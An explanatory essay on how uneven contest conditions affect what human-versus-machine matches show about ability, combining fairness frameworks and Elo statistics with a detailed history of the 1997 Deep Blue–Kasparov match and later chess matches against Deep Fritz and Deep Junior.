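# Uneven rules in human versus machine contests and what the results show about ability

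## What makes the rules of a human versus machine contest uneven?

In a human versus machine contest, a person or team competes against a computer program at a game or a set of problems. In 1991 and 1992, IBM's backgammon program TD-Gammon played more than a hundred games against some of the world's best players, and its last version lost a 40-game series to a former world champion by a single point. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and in 2019 a program from OpenAI beat the world champion team at the video game Dota 2. AI companies have since entered their models in programming and mathematics competitions.

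Journalists and researchers have often taken these results as evidence of more than skill at one game. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) reviewed press and academic accounts of the backgammon, chess, Go and video-game matches. They found that writers tended to move from a win at a game to speculating about machines that will outdo people at most tasks, though the examples were not collected as a representative sample. They also found repeated complaints that the two sides had not competed on the same terms.

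Identical rules can still favour one side. Suppose an organiser gives a person and a program the same 12,000-word document and one hour to answer twenty questions about it. A person who reads 240 words a minute needs fifty minutes to read it once, which leaves thirty seconds for each question. The program processes the document in a few seconds and has nearly the whole hour left for the questions.

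The one-hour limit is a contest condition, meaning anything the rules or the organiser fix that can affect the result, such as time, tools, information or the number of attempts. It is also an uneven rule, meaning a contest condition that either differs between the two sides or is the same on paper but hinders one side much more. Suppose the program then gets eighteen answers right and the person gets eleven. If someone concludes that the program understands documents better than people do, they are making a capability claim, which is a statement about what a system can do in general, drawn from a particular result.

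Uneven rules can work against the machine too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on AI models that act on their own, describes experiments in which human participants get instructions and practice trials while the model gets neither.

### Seven dimensions of fairness

Canaan and colleagues start from the idea, familiar from sport, that a contest is unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. Chess would be unfair if the physically stronger player started with better pieces, but rewarding strength does not make weightlifting unfair. They sort the usual complaints about human versus machine matches into seven dimensions, without presenting the list as complete.

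- Input: do both sides receive the same information in the same form? In Dota 2, OpenAI's program received the health and attack value of every unit in sight at every moment. A human player has to click on the units one by one to see those figures.
- Output: do both sides act through the same means, with the same speed and precision? The Dota 2 program could specify an ability and a target directly, where a person needs a combination of key presses and imprecise mouse movements.
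- Experience: how much have the two sides played beforehand? Game-playing programs have used more playing data than any human expert could acquire in a lifetime, as *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) points out. *AI GameStore* (2026) proposes to remove the difference by giving the machine and a typical human player the same amount of play.
- Knowledge: can each side use material that others compiled? Deep Blue had a database of opening moves and endgame positions, and most competitions between people ban such aids during play.
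- Compute: how much processing power does each side have? AlphaGo simulated possible continuations before it chose a move. The nearest human equivalent would be a spare board on which to try moves out, which competitive play also forbids.
- Psychological: do fatigue, fear and anxiety affect both sides? Ke Jie, another leading Go player who lost to AlphaGo, said that psychological factors are possibly "the weakest part of human beings".
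- Common-sense: do both sides know the same things about the world outside the game? A person who sees a coin, a spider and a fire in an unfamiliar video game will guess that the coin is for collecting, the spider for attacking and the fire for avoiding. In 2019 this dimension heavily favoured people. Language models have since picked up a good deal of such knowledge from text.

Some of the differences between the two sides are hard to measure. Compute could be compared in watts, but nobody can easily separate the energy a brain spends on chess from the energy it spends on everything else. Counting the positions each side examines would make the computer's advantage look enormous. Canaan and colleagues also consider money, which matters most when the question is whether a machine could replace a paid worker.

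Sports organisers already regulate differences in input and output between people, through weight classes, separate divisions for athletes with disabilities and bans on some drugs. Differences on the other five dimensions mostly count as skill. People praise a player who knows more openings, calculates further ahead or keeps a steadier nerve, but Canaan and colleagues observe that the same advantages may look unfair in a machine. There is some reason for this double standard, since a program can acquire its opening knowledge when an engineer copies a file. Two grandmasters have the same kind of memory and the same number of hours in a day, so a gap in opening knowledge between them reflects talent and work, which chess tournaments exist to rank.

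### Why complete fairness is out of reach

Canaan and colleagues argue that no organiser could remove all of these differences, and they follow the attempt in both directions.

An organiser could give the person aids to match the program's resources. The program has stored openings and tries out continuations, so the person could be allowed a book of openings and a second board. Some philosophers hold that it makes little difference to a thinker's abilities whether a resource is inside or outside the head. On that view, there is no obvious point at which to stop adding aids. The organiser could eventually give the person a copy of the opposing program, and the same algorithm would then choose the moves for both sides.

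The organiser could instead restrict the program, forbidding stored openings, then the search through future positions, then whatever else looks unfair. But everything a program does is following instructions, so a strict enough organiser could object to all of it, and no machine could ever demonstrate mastery of anything. Neither approach evens out the effect of nerves on the human player. A programmer could add random errors at tense moments, but that would defeat the purpose of building the best possible player.

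They conclude that a completely fair contest would need a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a full history of human-like experiences. They also conclude that success in any single game cannot establish human-level intelligence. They don't call the matches worthless, though, and they note that after a program reaches a milestone, researchers often build versions that need less human expertise, less training data or less extreme reaction speed.

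The argument about complete fairness seems correct, but it doesn't settle whether a particular match was fair. No two people match on all seven dimensions either. One finalist may have had better coaches, and another may sleep badly before big games. Every world championship would fail a standard of complete fairness, so that cannot be what people mean when they ask whether a match was fair.

### Matching the conditions that the claim names

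A more usable standard requires the two sides to match only on the conditions that the capability claim names or plainly depends on. In the reading contest, the one-hour limit is fair if the claim is that the program can answer questions about a long document faster than a person can, because that claim is about speed. If the claim is that the program understands documents better, the limit also tests how fast the person reads, so the organiser should have let the person finish reading before the clock started.

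Specialists in educational testing came to a similar view long ago. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, describe a fair test as one whose scores mean the same thing for everyone who takes it, and whose designers work to remove barriers unrelated to what it measures. Mislevy, Haertel and colleagues (2013), in *A “Conditional” Sense of Fairness in Assessment*, point out that making a test identical for all can make it less fair, because equal surface conditions may not yield equal evidence about the people taking it. For example, giving a student with poor eyesight a large-print history exam makes that student's mark easier to compare with the others.

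*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same thinking to AI. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of a score, and the paper argues that it depends on the claim as well as the test. If a system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is reasonable evidence that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence of human-expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also draws on things like common sense and adaptability. An imperfect contest is rarely useless, because a result that fails to support the broad claim may still support the narrow one. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief on the same work, reduces the method to three questions: what is the claim, what did the developers test, and do the two match?

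Canaan and colleagues come close to this position themselves when they say that the dimensions are not equally relevant to every game. AlphaGo relied on a human assistant to enter the board position and place its stones. A camera and a robot arm would have made the match more equal on input and output, but hardly anyone would say that AlphaGo would have been a better Go player with them.

Another test of fairness, from *When Are We Done with Games?* (2019), treats the competitors as black boxes. It checks only their perception and movement, then compares the match format with the one people use among themselves. By that standard, AI had not yet mastered Dota 2 or StarCraft II in 2019, because its wins over top professionals had come in restricted versions of the games and in limited competition structures. The test works well for judging whether a program can beat the best players at their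 own game, but it can't show whether a program learns as efficiently as a person, because it leaves out how much experience each has had.

If fairness is tied to the claim, a developer can pass the test by wording the claim narrowly. That seems acceptable as long as the narrow wording is reported with the result. A bigger difficulty is that most claims are loose. "The better chess player" leaves open whether the claim includes endurance over a week of games or memory for openings, and whether it concerns an underlying ability or only performance on the day. It is sensible to spell out each reading and check the contest conditions against it. The objection that Canaan and colleagues raise still applies to the loosest reading, human-level intelligence.

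### Elo ratings and standard errors

Some uneven rules have too small an effect to have changed a result. Judging this requires measuring the gap in ability between the two players and how much of a score could be luck.

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, scaled so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. The physics professor and chess master Arpad Elo devised the system, and FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted it in 1970. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The expected score s is the average number of points per game that a player should collect against a given opponent. For a player with a rating advantage of D points, the formula is

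s = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

and solving it for D gives the rating difference that a score implies:

D = 400 log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

The fraction s/(1 − s) is the odds. Berg explains in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* that every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the odds by ten. A player who scores three points out of four has s = 0.75 and odds of 3 to 1. The logarithm of 3 is 0.477, so the rating difference D is about 191 points. FIDE's official table (2023) gives 193 for the same score because it comes from a slightly different curve. An even score gives a difference of zero. A perfect score gives no finite difference, and the table enters 800.

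Chess ratings are meaningful only as differences between players who compete in the same pool. FIDE calls the scale arbitrary, and in March 2024 it compressed the lower part because real results had drifted away from the predictions. The formula for the change given in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) raises a rating of 1000 to 1400, though the player is no better than before. Chess programs have ratings well above 3000, but those in the list that Berg used earned their ratings against other programs. The difference between such a rating and a human champion's therefore does not reliably predict how a match between them would go.

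Elo points can also measure the effect of a contest condition. White moves first in chess, and Berg found from about 2.1 million games between strong players that this is worth roughly 35 points. Between equal players, it raises White's expected score from 0.50 to 0.55. Match organisers compensate by alternating who plays White.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average from a sample. It equals σ/√n, where n is the number of results and σ, the standard deviation, measures how widely single results scatter around their average. For games without draws, σ is √(s(1 − s)).

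For the player with three wins and one loss, σ is 0.43, and dividing by √4 gives a standard error of 0.22. One standard error either side of 0.75 gives a range of 0.53 to 0.97, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 23 to 584 points. With only four games, even this range is a rough guess. A player who wins 75 games out of 100 has the same average but a standard error of 0.043, which narrows the lead to between 153 and 234 points. Playing four times as many games halves the error. Draws also reduce it, because they make the scores vary less.

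The results of a short match cannot reveal a modestly uneven rule. In Berg's data, White scored on average 0.0407 points per game more than the ratings predicted, with a standard error of 0.000238. Those figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.34 points per game, so it would take nearly 300 games for an advantage of 0.04 to be two standard errors above zero. If a rule gave one side the same advantage in a six-game match, the score would not show it, and anyone looking for it would have to examine the rules.

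Playing more games does not correct for uneven rules either. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, describe classical test theory as the model behind most AI evaluations. The theory treats an observed score as a true score plus a random error that averages out to zero. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems break this assumption, because the phrasing of a question or the settings of a model can push scores consistently in one direction, and they add separate terms to the equation for such shifts. An uneven rule also pushes scores consistently in one direction. If the organiser of the reading contest used a hundred documents instead of one, they would measure the program's lead more precisely, but the person would still spend fifty minutes of every hour reading.

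## Did Deep Blue's 1997 win show that it was the better chess player?

Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov played two six-game matches. Kasparov won the first, in Philadelphia in February 1996, by 4–2. A rebuilt Deep Blue won the second, in New York in May 1997, by 3.5–2.5. IBM's history of the project, *Deep Blue*, describes the machine as the first computer system to defeat a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament time controls. The 1997 result supports that claim, but it is much weaker evidence that Deep Blue was the better player, because six games are very few and Kasparov had not seen any of the new machine's games beforehand.

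*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by the machine's builders, reports that the 1997 version had 480 chips designed for chess, more than twice as many as the 1996 version. In its longer searches, it examined an average of 126 million positions per second. The team spent most of the time between the matches on the evaluation function, which scores a position by adding up the values of features such as a safe king. They increased the number of features from about 6,400 to more than 8,000.

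### The published rules

Two texts give the match rules, but neither is the contract between Kasparov and IBM. *Rules*, a page that IBM put online for the audience, covers the 1996 match and includes a note that it condenses the contract. *A Blast from the past* (Yergin, 2005), a forum post, reproduces twenty clauses for the 1997 match without naming their source. A clause missing from either text may still have been in the contract.

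The time control, which limits each player's thinking time, was the same in both years. Each side had two hours for its first 40 moves, one hour for the next 20 and 30 minutes for the rest, and could carry unused time forward. The other main rules compare as follows.

| Condition | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The International Computer Chess Association, with Mike Valvo as arbiter | The Association for Computing Machinery chose an arbiter acceptable to both sides; an appeals board monitored the hall and both sides' facilities |
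| Changing hardware or software | IBM could do this at any time during play, but could work in the playing hall only when it was not Kasparov's turn | The same right, but work in the hall had to be absolutely necessary, and Kasparov got five extra minutes for maintenance there |
| Draws and resignation | The operator could offer a draw, accept one or resign without consulting the machine | The same |
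| Technical faults | Deep Blue's clock kept running on its turn, except in a power failure | The same, with an exception for anything that made the game unplayable |
| Operator's mistakes | The position and the clocks went back to where they had been | The same, plus five extra minutes for Kasparov |
| Printout | The operator gave the arbiter a computer printout within an hour of each game | No such clause |

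The 1997 text is slightly more favorable to Kasparov than the 1996 text on several points. Losing the 1996 printout clause may not have hurt him much, because it promised the printout to the arbiter and not to him. The promise was also part of the clause about keeping a written record of the moves, so "a computer printout of the game" may have meant only the moves, without the calculations behind them.

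The most uneven of these rules let IBM change the machine between games. Kasparov could also take advice overnight from a team that included the grandmaster Yuri Dokhoian, but his advisers could only make suggestions, whereas IBM's programmers could directly alter how Deep Blue scored a position. In 1996 IBM's team was allowed to "patch holes" but made no such repairs because it had too little time to test them, Murray Campbell told Horgan in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. In 1997 the developers did use the gaps between games to repair weaknesses that the match had exposed, according to the encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)*. Kasparov therefore couldn't count on finding the same weakness twice, as he had done in Philadelphia in 1996. There he lost the first game, studied the program's play and won three of the remaining five, as *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer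 and Plaat, 1997) recounts.

Kasparov also objected to restarts during play. In *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, a 2024 interview with Doggers, he said that the machine crashed more than once and that a restarted machine is in effect playing a new game. The objection has a technical basis. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chess chips, told Horgan that the same program on the same hardware might behave differently when restarted from the same position, because many processors search at once. A restart could therefore change the next move, but there is no particular reason to expect a better one, and the lost time came off Deep Blue's clock.

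The operator's right to decide about draws hurt the machine in 1996. With the match level at 2–2, Kasparov offered a draw on move 23 of game 5. The team declined, and Kasparov won the game and later the match. Monty Newborn, the computer scientist who organised that match, told Comeau in *On the scene with Deep Blue II* that the machine evaluated its position as losing when its team refused. IBM seems to have learned from this. Kasparov told Doggers that Miguel Illescas, one of the grandmasters on IBM's team, later described a strict order to offer a draw on move 20 of the final game in 1997. Kasparov resigned one move earlier. In both matches, then, Kasparov played against a machine and the people who managed it, and their judgement could gain or lose half a point.

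### IBM as opponent, sponsor and host

IBM supplied the opponent in 1997, paid for the match and controlled the venue. Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had a point in objecting, since IBM was paying everyone who was supposed to be impartial. They didn't doubt the officials' integrity, and they noted that the arrangement had not bothered him in 1996, when he won. Kasparov answers in the interview with Doggers that IBM did not organise the 1996 match in Philadelphia. He also cites Illescas for the more serious allegation that IBM replaced the guard beside his rest room with a Russian speaker who could follow his conversations with Dokhoian. He doesn't say what, if anything, the IBM team learned from this.

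Both sides had the same schedule, but it tired only Kasparov. They played two games on consecutive days, rested, played two more, rested for two days and then played the last two. Kasparov believes that game 6 would have gone differently with a free day before it. That is plausible, but the Philadelphia schedule in *Rules* was no easier. It also put games 5 and 6 on consecutive days, with only one rest day before them, and he won both.

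### What each side knew about the other

IBM's team could study Kasparov's whole career. He says he insisted on seeing Deep Blue's games in return, and that IBM agreed. As he told Doggers, the contract gave him only games from official competitions, and the new machine had played in none. He blames himself for not reading the contract more carefully.

Kasparov did have the six games from 1996. Schaeffer and Plaat mention that a smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, had also toured the country playing exhibition games. But the 1996 games came from a machine with a different evaluation function, and the 1997 Junior had 24 chess chips, compared with 480 in the full machine. The secrecy was at least partly deliberate, since IBM lists methods to disguise the computer's strategy among its preparations for the rematch.

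As a result, Kasparov prepared for a typical chess program. The usual advice was to avoid early confrontations, play slowly and wait for the machine to misjudge a quiet position. He wrote in *Time* after the match that this worked perfectly in game 1 and never again. In his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, quoted at length in Leto's forum post *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, Kasparov calls keeping Deep Blue hidden "the strongest move of the match" and argues that seeing even one of its less computer-like moves beforehand would have completely changed how he played.

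Kasparov is not a neutral judge of this, and he is partly to blame. Schaeffer and Plaat write that he refused to believe that a machine that searched so deeply and had been tuned so much by grandmasters could be much better than commercial programs. Still, he was not allowed to see the machine's games, which made that mistake much easier to make. Grandmasters normally prepare by studying an opponent's recent games.

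IBM's knowledge of Kasparov appears to have had less direct effect. Campbell and colleagues report that they prepared most thoroughly for the openings they expected from him, and that none of this preparation came up in the match. This was partly because Kasparov avoided his usual openings. In *A new era*, Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich describe how he decided just before game 2 to play a variation he thought the computer's database would not contain. Schaeffer and Plaat note that he lost with Black in games 2 and 6 after choosing openings that his rival Anatoly Karpov played and that he knew mainly from White's side. The preparation may therefore have helped IBM even though it was never used, because Kasparov tried to avoid it by playing positions he knew less well.

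### Stored openings and endgames

Deep Blue had three kinds of stored chess knowledge. One was its opening book, a collection of opening moves it could play without calculating, which covered about 4,000 positions. Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who worked with the team full-time, assembled most of it by hand, and Deep Blue checked every position in overnight runs. A small extra book held last-minute changes.

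The second was what Campbell and colleagues call the extended book, which summarised 700,000 games by grandmasters. It gave bonuses of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had chosen often, recently and successfully. Deep Blue preferred a move with a bonus of 10 points, or a tenth of a pawn, unless another move scored more than 10 points higher in its search. When one move stood out clearly, Deep Blue could play it without searching.

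Deep Blue also had endgame tablebases, which are databases that hold the correct result of positions with few pieces left. They covered every position with up to five pieces and some with six. Campbell and colleagues say these played no critical role in either match. Only game 4 in 1997 came near an endgame that would have needed them, and the chess chips' built-in patterns were enough to recognise the possible draws.

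The opening material made more of a difference. In game 2, Deep Blue took its first nine moves from the hand-made book and the next eight from the extended book without searching. It came out of the opening with a comfortable position and plenty of time. Human grandmasters also play familiar openings from memory, so the machine's advantage was mainly that it could store more and recall it more reliably.

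Game 6 is harder to judge. Kasparov's seventh move, with a pawn, allowed Deep Blue to sacrifice a knight for a powerful attack, and Kasparov resigned after nineteen moves. Schaeffer and Plaat call the pawn move a well-known opening blunder and suspect that he played two standard moves in the wrong order, but Kasparov told Doggers that he believed the machine would never make the sacrifice. A Slashdot review of Hsu's memoir raises the possibility that this was a reasonable gamble, because other programs of the time, including the 1996 Deep Blue, might well have lost the position after making the sacrifice.

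Accounts differ on why the new machine was ready for the sacrifice. Hsu and Benjamin both said that it had been in the opening book for weeks, but Illescas told the magazine *New in Chess* in 2009 that the team had worked on this very variation on the morning of the game. Kasparov had never played it before. *Kasparov slams Illescas 'confession'* (The Chess Connoisseur, 2009) reports that, in a letter replying to Illescas, he said such remarks went some way to justify his doubts about IBM. When Doggers later asked Illescas about the conflict, Illescas deferred to Benjamin, who he said knew that opening better.

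In either version, the stored move did much to decide the match. That doesn't make the win unfair, since many grandmasters would also have remembered the sacrifice if the blunder was as well known as Schaeffer and Plaat say. But a game decided by a remembered opening move is little evidence of which side could play better in an unfamiliar position.

### The accusation about game 2

Game 2 upset Kasparov more than any other. On move 37, Deep Blue moved a bishop to a central square instead of going after his pawns with its queen. This kept its advantage and left him no counterplay. Kasparov thought only the best players in the world could find such a move. After game 3, he publicly suggested that people might have been choosing moves for the machine.

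Schaeffer and Plaat attribute the move to Deep Blue's search, which first favored the queen move but gave it a lower score as the search went deeper. Campbell and colleagues write that if the score of the program's best move dropped by 15 points or more, it went past its normal time limit to look for something better. Deep Blue spent about fifteen minutes choosing its move, compared with its usual three. Kasparov was not satisfied, and told Doggers that he asked IBM for the line of play in which the queen move turned out badly, but that IBM never showed it to him.

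Eight moves later, Deep Blue attacked Kasparov's queen with a rook, and he resigned. By the next day, players following on the internet had found that he could have drawn by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the king cannot escape. Hartston (1997), in *Chess*, reports that IBM's C. J. Tan had the team test the key move on Deep Blue, which also evaluated the position as a draw after several minutes. Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls the position only "possibly drawn".

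Kasparov probably lost this half-point partly because Deep Blue's earlier games had been hidden from him. He saw that he could give some checks, but he assumed that a machine which had just played so well could not have overlooked a draw of that kind. In *Deep Thinking* he says that he would never have resigned the same position against a human. If he had known that Deep Blue was strong but made plenty of inaccuracies, he might have looked for the draw. Still, the rules left him free to play on, and checking whether a position is really lost is part of a chess player's job.

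IBM denied that anyone had intervened during a game. Chabris (2002) writes in *A Match for All Seasons* that he was in the Deep Blue control room for the whole match and saw no human intervention. Later programs provide evidence that doesn't rely on anyone's word. Kasparov reports in *Deep Thinking* that within five years, commercial programs on standard Intel servers could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best moves. He adds that the program on his laptop picked the bishop move in under ten seconds, rating it barely better than the queen move he had expected. "All" may be a slight exaggeration. In *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, Mader (2006) could not get two leading programs to choose the pawn capture that Deep Blue had played one move before the bishop move, even after a day or more of computing. Failing to reproduce one move is weak evidence of cheating, though, because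 different programs often prefer different moves.

The machine's logs were the obvious way to settle the matter during the match. Fine reported in *Deep Blue wins in final game of match* that Kasparov asked for printouts, and that IBM agreed to seal them each day but did not promise that he would ever see them. Daniel Sleator, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, where the project began, said such secrecy was highly unusual for something described as research. IBM had a legitimate reason to keep the logs from Kasparov between games, since they would have shown how the machine evaluated positions, but that reason applied only until the match ended. Two weeks later he was still waiting for the complete printouts, although IBM eventually published the logs online. The rules for his 2003 match against another program, summarised in ChessBase's *Man vs Computer*, required the operator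 to give the log file to the arbiter immediately after play.

In *Deep Thinking*, Kasparov withdrew his main charge, writing that he "was wrong" about what had most upset him and owed the Deep Blue team an apology. But in 2024 he told Doggers that all the bugs somehow seemed to work in IBM's favour, and he still found the preparation for game 6 suspicious.

### What six games can show

Suppose that none of these conditions had affected the score. The match would still not have shown who was stronger. Deep Blue's results were a loss, a win, three draws and a win, which makes 3.5 points out of 6, or an average of 0.583 per game. On the Elo scale this corresponds to a lead of

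D = 400 log₁₀(0.583 / 0.417) ≈ 58 points.

The squared distances of the six results from their average add up to 0.708. Dividing by five, the usual correction for a small sample, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.38. The standard error is then

0.38 / √6 ≈ 0.15.

Deep Blue's average score was 0.583 points per game, and one standard error either side of that is 0.43 to 0.74. In Elo terms, Deep Blue could have been about 50 points weaker than Kasparov or 180 points stronger. The match would have needed about 80 games for a score of 0.583 to be two standard errors above an even result.

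Luck alone can also produce such a result. If two equally strong players draw half of their games and split the wins evenly, each has about a 39% chance of scoring 3.5 or more in a six-game match.

The result was also not very surprising given what people knew beforehand. Newborn told Comeau that the 1996 machine had performed at a rating of 2700 and that doubling its speed was probably worth at least 60 points. That puts the new machine at about 2760, and Schaeffer and Plaat give Kasparov's rating as 2820. At those ratings, Deep Blue's expected score was 0.41 per game, or 2.5 points out of 6. It scored 3.5, only slightly more than one standard error above that. Newborn's estimate was based on few games, but anyone who trusted it before the match had little reason to give it up afterwards.

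If Kasparov had found the draw in game 2 and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. However, both sides missed chances in other games. Later analysis showed that Deep Blue could have drawn game 1, which it lost, and that Kasparov had at least one way to win game 4, which he drew.

Schaeffer and Plaat called the match a milestone in computing history, but when they asked whether Deep Blue was now better than the best human, they answered "No, at least not yet." They believed that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his opportunities. This argument has limits, because converting a good position into a win is part of chess, and a machine that defends bad positions well deserves credit for it. Their other argument is harder to answer. A human challenger had to beat other leading players to earn a match with the champion, but IBM got its match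 by offering enough money. Deep Blue had shown that it could compete with Kasparov, but nobody knew how it would do against Karpov or the rest of the elite. Deep Blue Junior's two preparation matches in 1997, both won by 1.5–0.5 against American grandmasters, gave little evidence of that.

### Kasparov's terms for a rematch

Within weeks of losing, Kasparov challenged IBM to a new match. Schaeffer and Plaat quote his terms, which were ten games over twenty days, with a free day after each game and the whole prize going to the winner. He wanted advance access to the logs of ten games Deep Blue had played against a neutral opponent, with his representative present, and he thought IBM should step down as organiser. At the press conference after game 6, he had called for "competitive chess", which according to Fine meant publishing the machine's earlier games and leaving the program alone during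 the match.

These terms addressed nearly all of his complaints and would have made the result much easier to interpret, but ten games would still have been a small sample. If scores had varied as much as in 1997, the standard error of the average score per game would have been about 0.12, and one side would have needed roughly 7.5 points out of 10 to be two standard errors above an even score.

IBM declined a rematch and retired the machine. Kasparov told Doggers that the company had nothing left to gain, since even a draw would have been a disaster for it. Hsu then spent more than a year, and some of his own money, obtaining the rights to the chess chip so that he could build a successor. His attempt collapsed in an exchange that Crowther (2000) published in *The Week in Chess 271*. Kasparov's agent, Owen Williams, would not risk the world title against an untested machine and told Hsu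 that it first had to become an established contender by playing many games, including some against other programs. Hsu wrote that he would have preferred a match without the title at stake, but that the sponsors he knew wanted only a title match.

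## What happened when later chess matches gave the human player more?

Later matches adopted several of the terms Kasparov had wanted for a rematch. Between 2002 and 2006, he and Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the world title from him in 2000, played four matches against commercial chess programs. Three were drawn, and the machine won the fourth. In at least three of the four, the rules entitled the human player to a copy of some version of the program, so surprise explains much less of the result than it may have in 1997.

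### A frozen program in Bahrain

Kramnik played eight games against Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002. The program came from ChessBase, a German chess software company that also publishes chess news. In ChessBase's *Vladimir Kramnik on Man vs Machine and world championships* (2002), Kramnik called it a mistake to face an opponent "you know nothing about" without specific preparation. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Kramnik versus Deep Fritz 2002*, ChessBase had to freeze the program's code several months before the match and give him exactly that version. Matthias Wüllenweber of ChessBase had promised it only a month in advance.

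*BrainsinBahrain website replies to Kasparovchess website questions* (Laight, 2001) reproduces more detailed terms, which the organisers gave before the September 11 attacks delayed the match by a year. The program had to give the same responses to a set of test positions as it had before the match, to help the arbiter detect an altered version. Between games, ChessBase could change only the opening book. It could add up to ten ply (five moves by each side) and make the program prefer other lines already in the book.

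The freeze reversed an advantage that IBM had in 1997. In game 1, Deep Fritz won a pawn but did not detect that its king could make no progress, and Kramnik drew easily. ChessBase's *The Berlin Wall Holds. Short Draw in Game 1* (2002) admits that the game had exposed a clear flaw and that the team could not repair it during the match. Kramnik won games 2 and 3 by playing conservatively and building long-term advantages that the program did not detect. ChessBase later recalled that he had spent a week practising against it.

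Kramnik then lost games 5 and 6, and the match ended 4–4. ChessBase's *SHOCKER! Iceman Kramnik loses game 5* (2002) calls his mistake in game 5 the worst blunder of his career. He made it with fifteen minutes left for six moves. In game 6 he sacrificed a piece for an attack and resigned when it failed, although analysts later suggested that the final position was a draw. Kasparov had blamed a similar resignation in 1997 partly on not knowing how Deep Blue played, but Kramnik may have made the same mistake against an opponent he knew well.

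Critics at the time worried that the terms favoured Kramnik too much. Asked whether he could find a winning game in advance and repeat it, the organisers said this might work once, but the program would then choose another opening. Wüllenweber added that small random factors in the software made it hard to prepare move by move. He also defended the early copy, arguing that people can learn from experience and that a contest with a machine should let them use that ability.

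### Log files and a committee in New York

Kasparov played six games against Deep Junior in New York in January and February 2003, for a prize fund of $1 million. The match ended 3–3. The rules, which ChessBase published in full, dealt with his suspicions from 1997 by giving independent experts access to the evidence. Both sides had to accept the members of an arbitration committee, and the arbiter had to follow its conclusions on technical matters.

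After each game, the committee received a log showing each stage of the program's search, its evaluation at that stage and the time it took for each move. The arbiter also received a copy of the program, so that officials could recreate a disputed position. Only the arbiter and the committee could read the logs. Under these rules in 1997, experts could have investigated the bishop move in game 2 immediately, without showing Kasparov how Deep Blue evaluated positions.

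The two sides also agreed not to prolong a pointless game to exploit Kasparov's fatigue or the time the machine lost while its operator entered moves. A game ended at once if it reached a position that Deep Junior's endgame database listed as drawn. These terms protected Kasparov only once a game had become pointless. The rules explicitly allowed either side to refuse a draw in a complicated position because the other might make a mistake, which a tired person is more likely to do.

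The rules gave Kasparov less to prepare with than Kramnik had received. ChessBase's summary says that he would get the latest version of the program six months before the event, but the clause itself sets no delivery date. It requires only that the copy be the version from the program's last official competition or, if more recent, the version from six months before the match. The two sides agreed on the final rules only five days before the first game. FIDE's *New York Sports Commission Endorses Man vs Machine* mentions that Deep Junior won the computer world championship in July 2002, so the copy may have been about half a year out of date.

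Deep Junior's team could also change anything it wished between games, including the opening book and endgame databases. The most uneven rule of the Deep Blue match therefore remained, although the committee could at least see which program had played each game.

In November 2003, Kasparov played four games against a version of Fritz called X3D Fritz. That match also finished level, at 2–2.

### An open book in Bonn

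Kramnik's second match against Deep Fritz, in Bonn in November and December 2006, gave the human player the most generous conditions of all. ChessPro's *Kramnik* reproduces the rules, which required ChessBase to deliver the final version of the program by 1 October, eight weeks before the first game. After that, ChessBase could correct crashes and obvious errors but could not add chess knowledge. It had to report every change in writing and demonstrate its effect on a test position. At any point in the match, Kramnik's team could copy the program from the tournament machine.

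Several other rules limited the program's stored knowledge or shared it with Kramnik:

- While Deep Fritz was playing from its opening book, Kramnik could see the book on his own screen, including how past games had gone and how strongly the program preferred each move. The arbiter switched the screen off when the program began to calculate.
- Between games, ChessBase could add at most ten ply to the opening just played and change the preferences among existing lines. The arbiter entered the changes, and a violation could cost the program the game.
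- The endgame tablebases could cover positions with no more than five pieces, counting the kings. When the game reached such a position, the operator had to tell Kramnik whether it was won, lost or drawn.
- After each game, Kramnik's team received a printout of the program's evaluations, search depth, expected moves and thinking time.

Kramnik also had a free day after every game, as Kasparov had wanted for his rematch. He could adjourn a game after six hours or 56 moves and continue on another day. The published rules didn't forbid him to analyse an adjourned position with his copy of Deep Fritz. Doing so would have come close to the absurd case Canaan and colleagues imagined, in which both sides use the same program.

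FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) records that Deep Fritz nevertheless won 4–2. In game 2, Kramnik overlooked that the program could checkmate him on its next move. His extra rights could not help him there, because the threat was visible on the board. The mistake left him a point behind before the last game, so he needed a win to level the match. He chose a sharp opening and lost. ChessBase (2006) reports that Deep Fritz left its opening book in that game with a tenth move new to tournament chess.

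### Why the results don't isolate the effect of the rules

These scores don't show that better conditions made no difference to the human players. Newborn (2011) points out in *2006* that the programs improved while the rules changed. A stronger program should have raised the machine's score, and better conditions for Kramnik should have lowered it, but the final score shows only the combined effect. Separating the two effects would have required playing the old program under the new rules or the new program under the old ones.

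Faster hardware was not the main reason for the improvement. Doggers reports in *Kramnik-Deep Fritz starts today* that Deep Fritz examined about eight million positions a second in 2006. That is roughly a sixteenth of Deep Blue's rate in its longer searches. Yet Kramnik had already found in 2001 that an earlier Fritz, running on an ordinary notebook computer, suggested better moves than Deep Blue's in almost every position from the 1997 games.

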